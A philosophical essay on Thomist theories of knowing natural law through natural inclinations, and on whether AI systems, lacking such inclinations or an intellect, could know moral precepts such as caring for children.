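He has three objections to the anthropological reading. First, Aquinas says that reason apprehends the goods. He does not say that it infers them or that it apprehends the inclinations first. Second, Aquinas believes that everyone knows the basic goods, including medieval peasants, who had no theory of human powers and could not have explained how those powers relate to what is good. Third, practical reason concerns what a person can achieve by acting. The peasant can make friends with her neighbours, but she cannot make it true that human beings are social. If she begins from that fact, she is studying human beings, not deciding how to live.

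The introspective reading is less demanding, since a person needs only to notice her own desires, but Matchulat still thinks it demands too much. Many people today constantly examine their feelings, but he doubts that every peasant did, and he points out that Aquinas, unlike Descartes, does not ask his readers to look inward to discover their nature. A person who treats her own inclinations as evidence is also still drawing a conclusion from something she observes. Matchulat admits that Maritain sometimes writes as if he held the introspective reading, notably when he describes the intellect listening to an inner melody, but does not believe it was Maritain's considered view. He finds Finnis's phrase about experiencing one's nature "from the inside" more ambiguous.

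The argument about peasants works well against the view that people must do philosophy before they can know that friendship is good, but less well against a more modest derivationist. The peasant has probably seen that people whom a village shuns go hungry in bad years and have nobody to nurse them. She needs no education to learn these facts about human beings, or to conclude from them that friendship is good. Matchulat can still object that she would be drawing a conclusion, whereas Aquinas writes of apprehending, but people draw some conclusions so quickly that they could not tell concluding from apprehending.

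### How an inclination might direct attention

Matchulat gives an account, which he thinks Aquinas could accept, of how the inclinations play this background role. He begins from the psychology of attention. When people enter a room, some things stand out and the rest recede, partly because of interests they already have. Matchulat proposes that natural inclinations likewise direct attention to instances of the basic goods. The peasant arriving at the well, for example, notices the women talking there before she notices how the stones are laid.

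The inclination also makes their company look attractive to her, not merely interesting. After enough such experiences, her practical intellect forms the general judgement that living with others is good. Synderesis then enables her to form the precepts and keep them. But synderesis needs experience, and Matchulat argues that people would not reliably get the right experience if nothing directed them to it. Without human inclinations, they might attend to the goods of cats or frogs instead.

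Research on selective attention supports only part of this account. People attend to many things they do not see as good, such as a wasp in the car. To explain why company seems good to the peasant, Matchulat must also claim that her inclination makes it look attractive. He bases this claim on Aristotle's saying that how an end appears to people depends on what they are like. The saying is plausible, but the research does not establish it. The research also does not show that anyone has natural inclinations in Aquinas's sense, since acquired interests direct attention too.

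Matchulat's remark about cats and frogs means that people don't naturally attend to the good of other kinds of creature. He accepts the traditional view that the human intellect can come to know anything that exists. Shepherds attend to the good of sheep all day and often understand it very well. Their case suggests that a knower can learn to attend to the good of another kind of creature if something else, such as a livelihood, gives it a reason to. A system that attended to human goods for some other reason might learn about them in the same way. This is an inference from the shepherd's case that Matchulat does not discuss.

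On his account, the peasant can know that company is good without being able to show that her inclinations are trustworthy, as long as they are in fact reliable. Philosophers call this an externalist and reliabilist view of justification, because the belief is justified by the reliability of its source, which the believer need not know about. This view explains how a belief that nobody can defend might still be knowledge, an explanation Maritain lacked.

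Matchulat also leaves room for argument. He distinguishes ordinary derivationism from a strong form in which the inclinations contribute to moral knowledge only as facts to reason from. In strong inclinationism, which he attributes to Grisez and Finnis, nobody can derive the goods. He defends a weak inclinationism, in which everyone first knows the goods with the help of background inclinations, and philosophers can afterwards derive them and explain why they are good. Aquinas sometimes argues this way, as when he says that suicide is wrong because it opposes the natural inclination to stay alive. Matchulat doubts that such arguments persuade people who have no sense of the good in question. He thinks one may first have to deal with the passions or customs that keep them from seeing it.

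Matchulat makes the most detailed attempt to connect Aquinas's remarks on chastity with his list of natural inclinations. Besides arguing from acquired inclinations to natural ones, Matchulat points out that Aquinas calls the natural inclinations seeds of the virtues and describes the fit between a thing and its natural good as a connaturality. The remark about seeds is good evidence that Aquinas saw the two kinds of inclination as related. The word "connaturality" is weaker evidence, since in the same article Aquinas says that heavy rocks, which cannot know anything, have a natural appetite for their proper place.

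### Jensen on knowing what a thing is for

Matchulat's peasant must have the inclination but need not know about it, whereas Steven Jensen, a Thomist philosopher in Houston, thinks she must know about it. In *Why G.E. Moore Could Have Used a Few Lessons in Thomistic Psychology*, Jensen (2023) argues for this from the meaning of "good". Moore, an English philosopher of the early twentieth century, had called goodness a "non-natural" attribute, which people perceive by a kind of intuition. Jensen replies that goodness is not basically an attribute. He compares it to being the opening move in chess. A pawn's move is an opening because it comes before all the others, not because of the way the pawn moves. Similarly, something is good because it completes a movement towards an endpoint. Sharpness is good in a knife because knives are for cutting, but there are no good or bad triangles because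 triangles are not for anything.

It follows that nobody can recognize a good without knowing the movement that it completes. In Jensen's example, Tony asks Suzie what makes a good hygrometer. She has no idea, because she does not know what a hygrometer is. When he tells her that it measures humidity, she immediately sees that a good one measures humidity well. Her knowledge of the good depends on her knowledge of a fact, even though she did not reason from premises to a conclusion. Jensen thinks the new natural lawyers saw that people grasp the basic goods without argument, and wrongly concluded that people grasp them without first knowing anything about human nature.

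The example also answers Matchulat's complaint that derivationists replace apprehension with inference, but it is a weaker answer to his point about peasants. A peasant knows what a knife is for, and roughly what eating is for, but it's less clear that she thinks of her mind as a power directed towards truth. Jensen would have to say that a vague awareness of this is enough.

Jensen also argues that knowledge of the good starts from inclinations that are not conscious desires. Before Anna can want pizza, she has to see it as good in some way. If seeing something as good always requires knowing an inclination towards it, the inclination she knows cannot be the desire for pizza, because that desire does not exist yet. It must be an inclination of another kind. The body, for example, turns food into flesh and energy whether or not the person chooses to digest, and the intellect tries to understand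 whatever is put before it. The argument is a problem for any view that starts from felt desires, as the introspective reading does. It does not count against Matchulat's view, since he also thinks that natural inclinations are not conscious, though he would reject the premise that people have to know them.

Suzie's knowledge, however, gives her no reason to measure humidity. She could learn just as quickly what makes a good thumbscrew. To reach a precept, Jensen has to explain how knowing what completes human beings leads to knowing what to do. His 2015 book, *Knowing the Natural Law*, is largely about this transition. According to a review in *Catholic Medical Quarterly*, he traces it through speculative knowledge, materially practical knowledge, virtually practical knowledge and action. Aquinas's remarks about builders illustrate these distinctions. A builder can consider what a house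 is, as he might consider a tree, although a house is something he could make. He can also work out how to build a house without intending to build it. His knowledge becomes fully practical when he directs it to building.

A text that both Jensen and Matchulat quote suggests what must move him from one stage to the next. In it, Aquinas says that human beings naturally will both the good in general and what suits their other powers, such as knowing the truth and staying alive. So a woman who recognizes that her intellect is made for truth also wants truth by nature. A knower without such a will might learn everything that Suzie learned, and learn it about human beings, yet have no reason of its own to act on it. Jensen does not draw this conclusion, but it would mean that even on a derivationist account, the knower must have inclinations before the knowledge can become practical.

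The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Jensen's *Knowing the Natural Law* agrees with him, against Grisez and Finnis, that speculative reason has to discover what human nature is before practical reason can form its principles. The reviewer criticizes Jensen's discussion of sex, which he thinks tries to read the purpose of sexuality almost directly from the sex organs. He recalls the English Dominican Columba Ryan's objection that a person is more than a complex of organs. The objection is a fair warning about the method in general, because even if each human power has an endpoint, somebody still has to judge how these endpoints fit together in a good life. Jensen's account of what completes each power does not by itself decide this.

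### Whether the good comes before the inclination

The philosopher Stephen Brock takes the inclinations in Aquinas's article to be inclinations of the will, which follow reason's understanding of the goods. Maritain, Matchulat and Jensen all assume the reverse order. On Brock's reading, reason sees that life and truth are good, and the will then naturally tends towards them. This fits Aquinas's general view that people will only what they have first understood as good. It can also account for the inclinations on Aquinas's list that human beings share with stones and animals, since Aquinas says that the will naturally desires existence and life. But if Brock is right, the inclinations do not explain how people come to know the goods, and in the article that explanation has to come from reason alone.

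Van Dyke's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Thomistic Account of Natural Understanding of the Human Good*, defends a similar order against the theologian John Bowlin. Bowlin claims that the intellect apprehends certain things as good because the will is naturally disposed to them. Van Dyke objects that the will cannot move the intellect until the intellect has presented it with some particular good, at least implicitly. Matchulat can probably escape this objection, because he allows that the inclinations may be only the occasion for the intellect's judgement, and because powers other than the will have inclinations too. Maritain is more vulnerable to it because he wrote that feelings and the will guide the intellect.

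Van Dyke is equally critical of Finnis, who says that a practical truth anticipates something people can bring about rather than corresponding to something that already exists. Van Dyke asks where, in that case, the mind gets its idea of the good, and why that idea should have any authority over what people do. His own answer starts from the experience of other things, especially other people, as real and good. He holds that the first good people grasp practically is knowing the truth, and that they discover this good when they judge something to be so. This ties practical knowledge closely to speculative knowledge, though it seems odd that a child would find truth worth pursuing before food or her mother's company.

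*Aquinas on Natural Law, Natural Inclinations, and Absolute Moral Norms* (2025), the most recent contribution, gives more weight to ordinary activity. It argues that people come to know the human good while seeking particular goods that complete their powers. The peasant would learn what friendship is worth by making friends, not by studying human nature beforehand. But she must already find some particular company attractive to seek it, so the account still needs something like Matchulat's background inclinations or Brock's prior insight to explain why she starts. The article also insists that the body is part of a rational creature's flourishing, not merely its biological support. This suggests a knower without a body would miss part of the seeking through which people learn, though the article is about human beings, not machines.

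The table shows what an inclination does on each reading. The last column is partly inference, since most of these writers did not ask what any knower would need.

| Reading | What an inclination does | What the knower needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maritain | Guides the intellect's judgement without reasoning | To have the inclination |
| Introspective reading | Serves as evidence that its object is good | To have the inclination and notice it |
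| Grisez and Finnis | Provides experience in which reason sees a good | Experience of the inclination, or a substitute |
| Doolan | Consists in reason's readiness to form the right judgements | Reason |
| Jensen | Reveals a good as the completion of a movement | To know of the inclination |
| Matchulat | Directs attention and makes goods look attractive | To have the inclination, not to notice it |
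| Brock | Follows reason's understanding of the good | Reason, which comes first |

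## The case that AI cannot know natural law, as Thomists and the Church have put it since 2023

If Maritain is right that only a being with the inclinations of human nature can know natural law, it seems to follow that an AI system doesn't know it. Several Thomists and Vatican bodies have written since 2023 about whether AI can judge morally, but they mostly argue instead from the claim that a machine has no rational soul, doesn't understand what it produces, or has no body and no life to learn from. A machine might have one of these things without the others, so the arguments need to be considered separately.

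### First principles and the soul

In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) asks whether AI could acquire virtues. He starts with a deliberately thin definition of virtue as a stable disposition that improves how an agent uses one of its powers. His example is a spellchecker that works from a dictionary and gradually learns to handle irregular verbs its users type. It has acquired a lasting disposition to do its work better, so on this definition it could have a virtue.

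Aquinas's full account requires much more, including the intellectual virtue of understanding, which is the habit of grasping first principles without inference. These include the principle that good should be pursued and evil avoided. Knowledge, the virtue of drawing conclusions, depends on understanding. Tabaczek allows that a machine might draw correct conclusions by following rules of logic. He doubts that it could grasp the first principles, because that requires comprehending what goodness and truth are, and he finds it hard to imagine Alexa or Siri doing so.

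Those were weak examples even in 2024. Tabaczek also quotes two philosophers of AI who claimed in 2022 that no computer could hold a meaningful debate with a sharp toddler, a claim that is now plainly out of date. But he gives little weight to what machines can't yet do. His main argument is that human intellect and will belong to an immaterial soul, and that nobody can develop such a soul from matter. A reader who accepts Aquinas's account of the soul has good reason to agree, however well machines perform. Tabaczek adds that dualists, and philosophers who identify thoughts with brain processes, would probably also deny that machines can have human minds. He does not discuss functionalism, which defines a mental state by the part it plays in a system's workings and is the view most favourable to thinking machines.

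Tabaczek accepts that one could attribute appetites, in Aquinas's wide sense, even to an AI. However, he distinguishes the goals that natural things have because of what they are from the goals that engineers give to machines. He considers whether a trained system might develop dispositions with some direction of their own, but replies that these would still derive from what the engineers put in, and that a machine is an aggregate of parts and not a single natural thing. On his account, AI may have inclinations of a sort, but it cannot grasp the first principle because it has no human intellect.

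### Virtues on loan

*How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (Xu 2024) applies Aquinas's ideas to Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's proposal for a "Socratic" moral adviser, an AI system that would help people with moral decisions by questioning them, but leave the decision to them. It might ask a user whether she has noticed that two of her beliefs contradict each other, or whether she is fit to make an important decision after sleeping badly.

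Xu argues that such an adviser could not be virtuous as people are. Aquinas locates the virtues in the rational soul, which the adviser lacks, and thinks they direct people to God as their ultimate end, whereas the adviser's ends come from its designers. The highest virtues, such as charity, are gifts of God that no mathematical model can capture. Xu also says that virtue has not become the adviser's "second nature", as it becomes a person's through habit. This is the closest he comes to connaturality, since Aquinas's chaste man judges from such a habit. But Xu uses the point to deny that the adviser has virtue, and he does not discuss how anyone knows natural law.

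The argument about God's gifts has no bearing on natural law, because Aquinas thinks people know its general precepts without grace. Xu also assumes that virtuous advice can come only from a virtuous adviser. Aquinas's student of ethics, who judges rightly about chastity without being chaste, is a counterexample if "virtuous advice" means advice that leads to right action. Xu deals with the difficulty by saying that the AI adviser has "delegated virtues", meaning that its designers give it purposes that belong to human virtue. Its questions can then help users become better people.

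### Contradiction and shame

In *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture to the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas in Rome, Pakaluk (2026) denies that AI understands anything and says it only "predicts the speech of those who do". He supports this by considering what happens when people discover that they have contradicted themselves about something important.

His example is a Protestant who believes that Scripture alone is the rule of faith. A friend points out that Scripture neither teaches this nor lists which writings count as Scripture. The man may put the matter out of his mind, decide that so many admirable Christians can't be wrong, or spend years thinking it through. Pakaluk believes the man's response reveals his character and may change it. He doesn't think anything similar happens when a model becomes better at predicting what people would say.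 An AI belongs to no community before which it could feel ashamed. It has no life story, because it exists in separate sessions. It also has no natural end, and its only goal is to predict the next fragment of text.

The claim about prediction fits the first stage of training better than the later ones, in which developers also reward correct answers to mathematical problems. That looks like an aim at truth, even if people imposed it. Pakaluk also objects that a user can get AI to assert a contradiction. But people can do this on request too, and he does it himself with "Snow is white, and snow is not white". He is more convincing when he describes what a contradiction can mean to someone who cares about the truth. Still, a person can understand a contradiction without being troubled by it, as a cynical barrister may when she sees that her case contradicts itself and hopes the jury won't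 notice.

Pakaluk does not mention natural law or connaturality in the lecture. He denies that AI has any end by nature, which in effect denies it the natural appetite for truth that Aquinas attributes to the intellect. But he treats the lack of a natural end as one of six signs that AI doesn't reason as people do, not as an explanation of why it lacks moral knowledge in particular.

He also doubts that AI could question people as Socrates did, because Socrates was trying to bring others to something he already saw. Xu expects more from a Socratic adviser and seems to be right, because the user has to feel the force of the contradiction. People have changed their minds after noticing a contradiction in their own old letters.

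### The body and knowledge "from within"

The Holy See's Centre for Digital Culture invited twenty North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists to study AI from 2020 to 2023. Their AI Research Group produced *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The title of its third chapter describes consciousness as a "sine qua non", an indispensable condition, of relationality and intelligence. An objection based on consciousness differs from one based on inclination, because inclinations in Aquinas's sense need not be conscious.

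*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, gives the body a larger place. It follows Aquinas in distinguishing the intuitive grasp of truth from step-by-step reasoning, holds that the intuitive grasp comes first, and denies that AI can think. It also argues that human intelligence develops through bodily life, including the senses, emotions and dealings with others, and that people can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. An AI system has only data, although the data include records of such experiences. The note adds that only human beings have a conscience that calls them to love and do good and to avoid evil, which is almost Aquinas's first precept.

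The Vatican comes close to the idea of inclination when it denies that AI has "the openness of the human heart to truth and goodness". It also counts desiring and loving among the capacities that make human beings rational. But when it discusses intelligence and moral agency, it does not appeal to connaturality or claim that people learn moral precepts through what they desire. It also does not explain why a knower of another kind would need a body. It says that the human spirit does not normally know without one, but this is a claim about human beings, and Aquinas thought that angels know a great deal without bodies. The Vatican is also surprisingly cautious in saying that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, since one would expect this inability to be permanent if machines cannot think.

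Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is a formal letter of papal teaching on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and the Vatican released it ten days later, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). The passage closest to Maritain is in an extract, *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, that an Indian newspaper printed. In it, Leo writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He says they have no moral conscience, because they do not judge good and evil, and that they don't understand what they produce, "for they lack the affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom.

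Leo XIV's word "for" makes the lack of an affective perspective a reason why AI does not understand. Tabaczek and Pakaluk also hold that a machine lacks intellect or understanding, but they don't derive this from its lack of feeling. Leo's claim resembles Maritain's view that people know some things only because of how they are inclined. But the Pope is writing about understanding in general and doesn't mention natural law, inclination or connaturality in the passage. He may also mean felt emotions rather than inclinations in Aquinas's sense.

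Leo XIV warns in the same extract that statements about AI quickly become outdated and that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how their systems work. His flat denial that the systems understand anything therefore looks too confident. He could reply that he bases it on what they plainly lack, such as a body and a life among other people, and not on a theory of their inner workings. But then he needs to show that understanding requires these things, and in the extract he only asserts it.

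Pope Leo also writes in the encyclical, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo breaks new ground with encyclical on AI* (2026), that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing the other as a person. This is persuasive about someone who has to decide what to do and answer for it, but less so about a student of ethics, who judges somebody else's case on paper and takes no responsibility for the outcome.

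### The argument from Maritain's theory

None of these writers sets out the argument that Maritain's theory suggests, and Maritain never applied the theory to AI. The argument below is a reconstruction.

1. Whoever knows natural law in the strict sense knows it through the inclinations of human nature.
2. To know something through these inclinations, a knower must have them.
3. An AI system has none of the inclinations of human nature.
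4. Therefore, an AI system does not know natural law in the strict sense.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Maritain supplies the first premise, but he was writing about how people know natural law, while the premise covers every possible knower. He would probably have accepted the extension, since he excluded from natural law in the strict sense anything that people know only by reasoning. But he made an exception for the preamble to the law, "do good and avoid evil", which people know from its concepts, so the argument doesn't show that AI cannot know it. This is the principle that Tabaczek doubts AI could grasp. Someone who accepted both arguments could hold that AI cannot know the preamble because it has no intellect, and cannot know the rest of the law because it has no human inclinations.

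Tabaczek would probably reject the first premise, since he follows Aquinas in assigning first principles to understanding, an intellectual virtue. The Vatican gives a similar place to the intuitive grasp of truth, which seems to fit Doolan's reading of Aquinas better than Maritain's. Grisez and Finnis reject the premise because they think reason itself grasps the basic goods. Simon and Nevitt reject it for the more modest reason that people can know at least some precepts both by inclination and by reasoning. Leo XIV gives the premise the most support of the recent writers, but only if what he says about understanding love and friendship also applies to moral precepts.

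The second premise looks almost trivial, and the Pope's phrase "from within" suggests that he would accept it. One might reply that a knower could rely on the inclinations other people reveal in their words and actions. Xu's adviser works somewhat like this, because its purposes come from the virtues of the people who made it. But Xu doesn't claim that delegated virtues give the adviser moral knowledge of its own.

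Pakaluk would fully endorse the third premise, since he thinks that AI has no natural end at all. Xu and the Vatican support it by tracing a system's goals to the people who design it. Tabaczek's support is more careful, since he can accept that an AI has appetites in the wide sense and still deny that they are those of human nature. A critic might answer that drives that developers build or train into a system could serve the same function as human inclinations, whatever their origin.

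The premise may also be too strong. Aquinas holds that every substance has an inclination to stay in existence, and a computer is made of substances even if it is not one itself. A follower of Maritain can reply that the human inclination to stay alive is different because reason permeates it.

### Lacking inclinations and lacking an intellect

If AI has no intellect, it knows nothing. It doesn't know that children need care, that salt dissolves in water, or that a whole is greater than its part. Its ignorance of natural law then comes from its lack of intellect, not from a lack of inclinations. Even if engineers gave it a body, hunger and a child to look after, it still wouldn't know that it ought to feed the child, just as a dog doesn't.

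Maritain's theory supports the narrower conclusion that a machine would lack only the knowledge of natural law that comes from having human inclinations. On this view, it might still understand chemistry, follow a proof and know what Aquinas wrote about theft. It could even have moral science, as Maritain's cowardly philosopher does.

Different discoveries would therefore count against each argument. Good evidence that a machine understood what it said would refute Pakaluk but not the argument from Maritain. If a machine turned out to have acquired the inclinations of human nature, that argument's third premise would be false, though Pakaluk could still maintain that the machine understood nothing.

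It is hard to say what evidence of understanding would satisfy these writers. The Vatican calls it reductive to judge intelligence only by whether a system gives appropriate responses, and Tabaczek relies on the soul, which no test of a machine's answers could detect. Test results, whether good or bad, therefore do not count for or against their view.

A Thomist can consistently hold that AI lacks both intellect and inclinations, but then the lack of an intellect is enough to show that AI cannot know natural law. Connaturality makes a difference only if one grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine could understand something.

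### Correct answers without knowledge

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she may stop visiting her father, who has dementia and no longer recognizes her. It answers that she owes him care, that her company may still comfort him, and that she also has to consider her health and her children. A wise friend might have told her the same. Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that the chatbot didn't reach this answer as her friend would have, by judging partly through his attachment to his own parents. They give her no reason to think the answer is wrong.

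The recent writers also allow for such answers. On Pakaluk's account, a system that predicts well what people with understanding would say should often produce true statements about morality. Tabaczek suggests that a medical system could have "machine-based" prudence. With enough information about a patient and what he needs to flourish, it could judge properly between treatments without grasping human nature the way a prudent doctor does. The Vatican accepts that AI can help people make decisions, as long as human beings remain ultimately responsible for them.

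But a system that predicts what people say can also reproduce their mistakes. A model trained only on the books of a slave-owning society would probably defend slavery fluently. Maritain would have to grant that people share this weakness, since such a society can corrupt their inclinations too.

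## How a knower without human inclinations might still know natural law

The argument from Maritain's theory fails if somebody can know natural law without having human inclinations. Aquinas believed that God and the angels know human affairs very well, though they have neither human bodies nor human desires. He also thought that a student could reason correctly about a virtue he lacked. Other philosophers have tried to derive moral values from facts about human needs, or have asked whether one person can learn what is right by taking another's word for it. A machine might be able to know natural law in any of these ways. The precept that parents ought to care for their small children is a hard test of whether it could, because Aquinas connects this precept with an inclination that people share with other animals and that machines do not obviously have.

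### God and the angels

Aquinas holds that an angel is an intellect without a body. In New Advent's *The will of the angels*, a translation of one question from the *Summa*, he denies that angels have any appetite that depends on the senses, so they do not get hungry, angry or afraid. They can love and be glad, but only in the sense that they wish someone well or rest content in some good. They also lack temperance as human beings have it, because they have no bodily desires to moderate. So if an angel rightly judges that a married man should refuse a late invitation from a colleague, it cannot be judging as the chaste man does.

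Yet Aquinas argues in *Of the Angel's Knowledge of Material Things* that angels must know individual human beings because they guard them, and "No one can guard what he does not know." They also know about appetites they do not share. A doctor can tell some of a patient's emotions from his pulse, and angels are much better at reading such signs, though only God knows what a person is thinking or choosing. A guardian angel therefore presumably knows that a newborn needs milk and that its parents ought to provide it, as we would expect of any guardian. Aquinas does not use this example.

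God needs no signs because, as Aquinas holds in *Of God's Knowledge*, he knows other things by knowing himself as their cause. God knows in one simple act what human beings know through separate acts of understanding principles, drawing conclusions and judging what to do. Aquinas adds that what is known exists in the knower in the way that suits the knower. A being can therefore know human good without being human or wanting what human beings want.

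If Aquinas is right, some possible knowers of natural law do not need human inclinations. A follower of Maritain can reply that Maritain meant only knowers who have to learn about human good, which God and the angels do not. In *Of the Medium of the Angelic Knowledge*, Aquinas says that angels receive likenesses of things from God together with their nature. Human souls begin without such likenesses and have to draw them from things through the body, which is why he thinks human souls have bodies.

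Like an angel, a language model gets most of its general information before it meets any of its users. But an angel's information comes from God, who made human beings, while the model's comes from human writing, which contains many mistakes. Aquinas also thinks that a thing can know because it is immaterial, and that plants know nothing because they are wholly material. The principle that allows angels to know human good therefore seems to exclude machines. A reader who rejects the principle can still use angels as a thought experiment. Aquinas's account of them shows that he saw no contradiction in an intellect that knows human good without human desires, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could build one.

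The example is also limited because Aquinas's angels have a will, which New Advent's translation describes as an inclination towards good in general. So the example shows that a knower doesn't need bodily appetite, but it leaves open whether something that wanted nothing could know what ought to be done.

On Aquinas's account, whatever has an intellect also has a will, so there could be no AI that understands everything and wants nothing, as people often imagine. Anyone who follows him and grants that a machine understands what is good should therefore expect it to want what is good too. This inference doesn't give the machine a mother's attachment to her baby, which an angel also lacks.

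### Whether a superior intellect would see the law more clearly

In *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, Gonçalo Costa, writing as The Respectable Thomist, claims that no machine can have a real intellect, but that if one had an intellect surpassing ours, it would grasp the natural moral law far more clearly than people do. Unlike the machines in films, it would therefore never try to exterminate humanity. He thinks such films assume that the will is blind and that reason only finds the means to what the will wants, whereas Aquinas taught that the intellect comes first and guides the will. Since a healthy person can simply see that wiping out the human race is evil, Costa argues, a superior intellect would see this more clearly.

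Maritain would deny that a powerful intellect can make up for lacking sound inclinations, because he thinks a person's moral knowledge depends on them. Even on other accounts, a more powerful intellect might not see more of the moral law. If Matchulat is right that inclinations direct people's attention to human goods, a superior intellect without them might understand whatever it considered but seldom consider goods such as the care of babies.

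Costa also claims that such an intellect would act well, but the demons of his own tradition make this difficult to maintain. They are fallen angels, and Aquinas does not dispute an objector's statement that sin left their nature unchanged. So they have intellects far superior to any human being's, yet they wish people harm. The Catholic Treasury Network, summarizing another question in the *Summa*, reports that fallen angels can be wrong about supernatural things because they are cut off from divine wisdom. Costa could say that this explains their wickedness, but it does not explain why they would fail to see that harming a child is wrong, which people can know by natural reason.

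In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026), who is not a Thomist, asks whether an AI might come to share human values without being forced to. If moral truths are objective in the way mathematical truths are, humans, AIs and extraterrestrials could all discover them, just as they could all prove the same theorem. She calls this only "a decent chance", because people would still have to find out what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them. She also distinguishes recognizing an obligation from being compelled to act on it, since a free agent can recognize what it ought to do and do something else.

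The comparison with mathematics suits some precepts better than others. An extraterrestrial whose young hatched able to look after themselves would have no precept about caring for them. It could discover that human parents have such a precept, but only by learning how human beings live, and proving a theorem doesn't require that kind of knowledge.

### Where a moral scientist gets his first principles

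Aquinas's unchaste student and Maritain's cowardly philosopher both answer moral questions correctly. Maritain says that such a person finds the answer by consulting his concepts, and that moral science gives him a "merely intellectual conformity" with the truths it contains. A machine with moral science might reason that a baby cannot feed itself, that its parents are responsible for its existence, and that people must not abandon those who depend on them. It would conclude that the parents ought to feed the baby.

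The last of these premises is already moral, so the machine must have got it from an outside source. Aquinas's student doesn't have this problem, because he lacks only chastity and can see for himself that good is to be pursued. On Maritain's account, the philosopher also works on material that came from inclination, so a machine with no inclinations would have to take its starting points from others.

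A science can legitimately borrow its first principles. Near the start of the *Summa*, Aquinas defends theology as a science although its principles come from revelation, and he compares it to music, whose principles musicians take on trust from arithmetic. A musician can know that certain notes harmonize without proving anything about ratios. Perhaps a machine could likewise take its moral principles from human beings and work out the rest.

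The comparison works only in part. Someone must know the borrowed principles first-hand, and since that would be human beings, the machine's moral science would always depend on theirs. It is also odd to take a self-evident principle on trust. A person who believes that a whole is greater than its part only because his teacher told him so has probably not understood what a whole is. Similarly, a machine that accepts on trust that good is to be pursued may not understand "good", in which case its conclusions about babies rest on a sentence it doesn't understand.

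An AI might be able to find a moral principle by reason alone. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, describe one candidate: anyone who acts for certain reasons must be able to believe rationally that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from a shop because he would like one and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and he couldn't get away with it. He therefore can't rationally believe that his reasons would still hold, so the theft is wrong by this test. The test treats the man's wants as facts about him, so an AI could apply it without sharing them.

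Kim and colleagues do not apply the test to children, but we can apply it to two fathers who leave their babies crying because they want to sleep. The first also reasons that the neighbours will see to the baby. If all tired parents relied on their neighbours, the neighbours would be relying on him, so he fails the test. The second does not care what happens to his baby. His reasons would still hold if every parent like him did the same, so he passes, although he is the worse father. The test therefore rules out taking advantage of others, but not indifference to them. Kim and colleagues also mention rules about respecting autonomy and maximizing utility. The second father would violate the utility rule, but only because that rule already assumes that the baby's welfare matters.

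### Deriving the precept from facts about human beings

If derivationists such as McInerny are right, the assumption that a baby's welfare matters comes from knowing what human beings are. Hou and Green (2023) try something similar in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*. To work out which values developers should give AI systems, they look for values that human existence requires, and they find five: survival, survival across generations, society, education and truth. They point out that all five appear in one short passage of Aquinas about the foundations of ethics. They do not rely on his authority, and they also find the values in Aristotle, Confucius and the United Nations' development goals.

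A precept about children follows quite easily from facts that a being with no interest in children could learn from a library. Human beings grow old and die, so humanity will end unless they have children. Babies cannot survive alone, and they have fewer detailed instincts than other animals and must learn how to live from older people. If humanity is to continue, then, adults must feed, protect and teach the young.

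The facts show only what must happen if humanity is to continue. Kim and colleagues, like Hume, insist that an "ought" needs a further premise. Hou and Green try to supply one by arguing that the opposite value is absurd. They say that people who chose extinction would be "valuing not valuing", because nobody would be left to value anything. But a pessimist who hopes that humanity will die out does not contradict himself, though he may be badly wrong. Choosing extinction is no more contradictory than the members of a club voting to dissolve it, which also ends their voting.

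A Thomist can supply what is missing from the first precept: the continued life of human beings is good for them, so they ought to pursue it. A machine could follow this reasoning and accept its conclusion, but the conclusion is about what human beings ought to do, and it leaves open whether the machine ought to do anything about it. Hou and Green admit that their ethic is centred on human beings. They suggest that every species has its own foundational values, and that an AI agent might have values that conflict with human ones.

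The derivation also proves less than most parents believe. Hou and Green's values apply to groups, and they say that not everyone has to reproduce. A society that brought up all its children in well-run public nurseries would respect all five values, so the argument so far doesn't require a particular mother to look after her own baby. A derivationist could add further facts, such as that babies thrive when the same few people care for them, and a machine could leard those too. But a mother usually knows that her baby is hers to look after without having heard of these facts, and any theory that relies on them has to explain how she knows it.

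### Taking other people's word for it

A language model learned what it can say about babies from what people have written, rather than deriving it from biology, so the nearest human comparison may be somebody who learns what is right from others. Philosophers call this moral testimony. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that there is something wrong with relying on it. She imagined a woman who has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells the woman that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without further thought. Hills allows that the woman may now know that it is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding because she can't explain why or work out what follows for similar cases. Hills thinks this matters because good people act for the reasons that make their actions right.

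In the same year, Sarah McGrath asked why deferring to someone on a purely moral question seems odd when deferring about most other things does not. She has also argued that moral experts are hard to identify because nobody has independent access to the moral facts to check the experts' judgements against. We can check a weather forecast by waiting to see whether it rains, but we have no comparable way to check a moral judgement.

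Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that people ask their friends for moral advice all the time and nobody objects. She thought that when asking seems odd, it is because the person who asks has some other fault. David Enoch argued in 2014 that people who have good reason to think someone else more reliable ought to defer to that person, because otherwise they run a greater risk of doing wrong. Enoch agreed that people who defer may be missing something valuable, such as understanding, but thought that avoiding wrongdoing mattered more.

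Sliwa's reply applies well to language models, though none of these philosophers was writing about them. A father who had to ask whether he should feed his baby would alarm people, even if he believed the answer, because a human parent ought to know already. A machine that had to learn this from people would show no fault of character. If its own moral judgement were doubtful, Enoch's argument would give it a strong reason to defer, provided it could have reasons at all.

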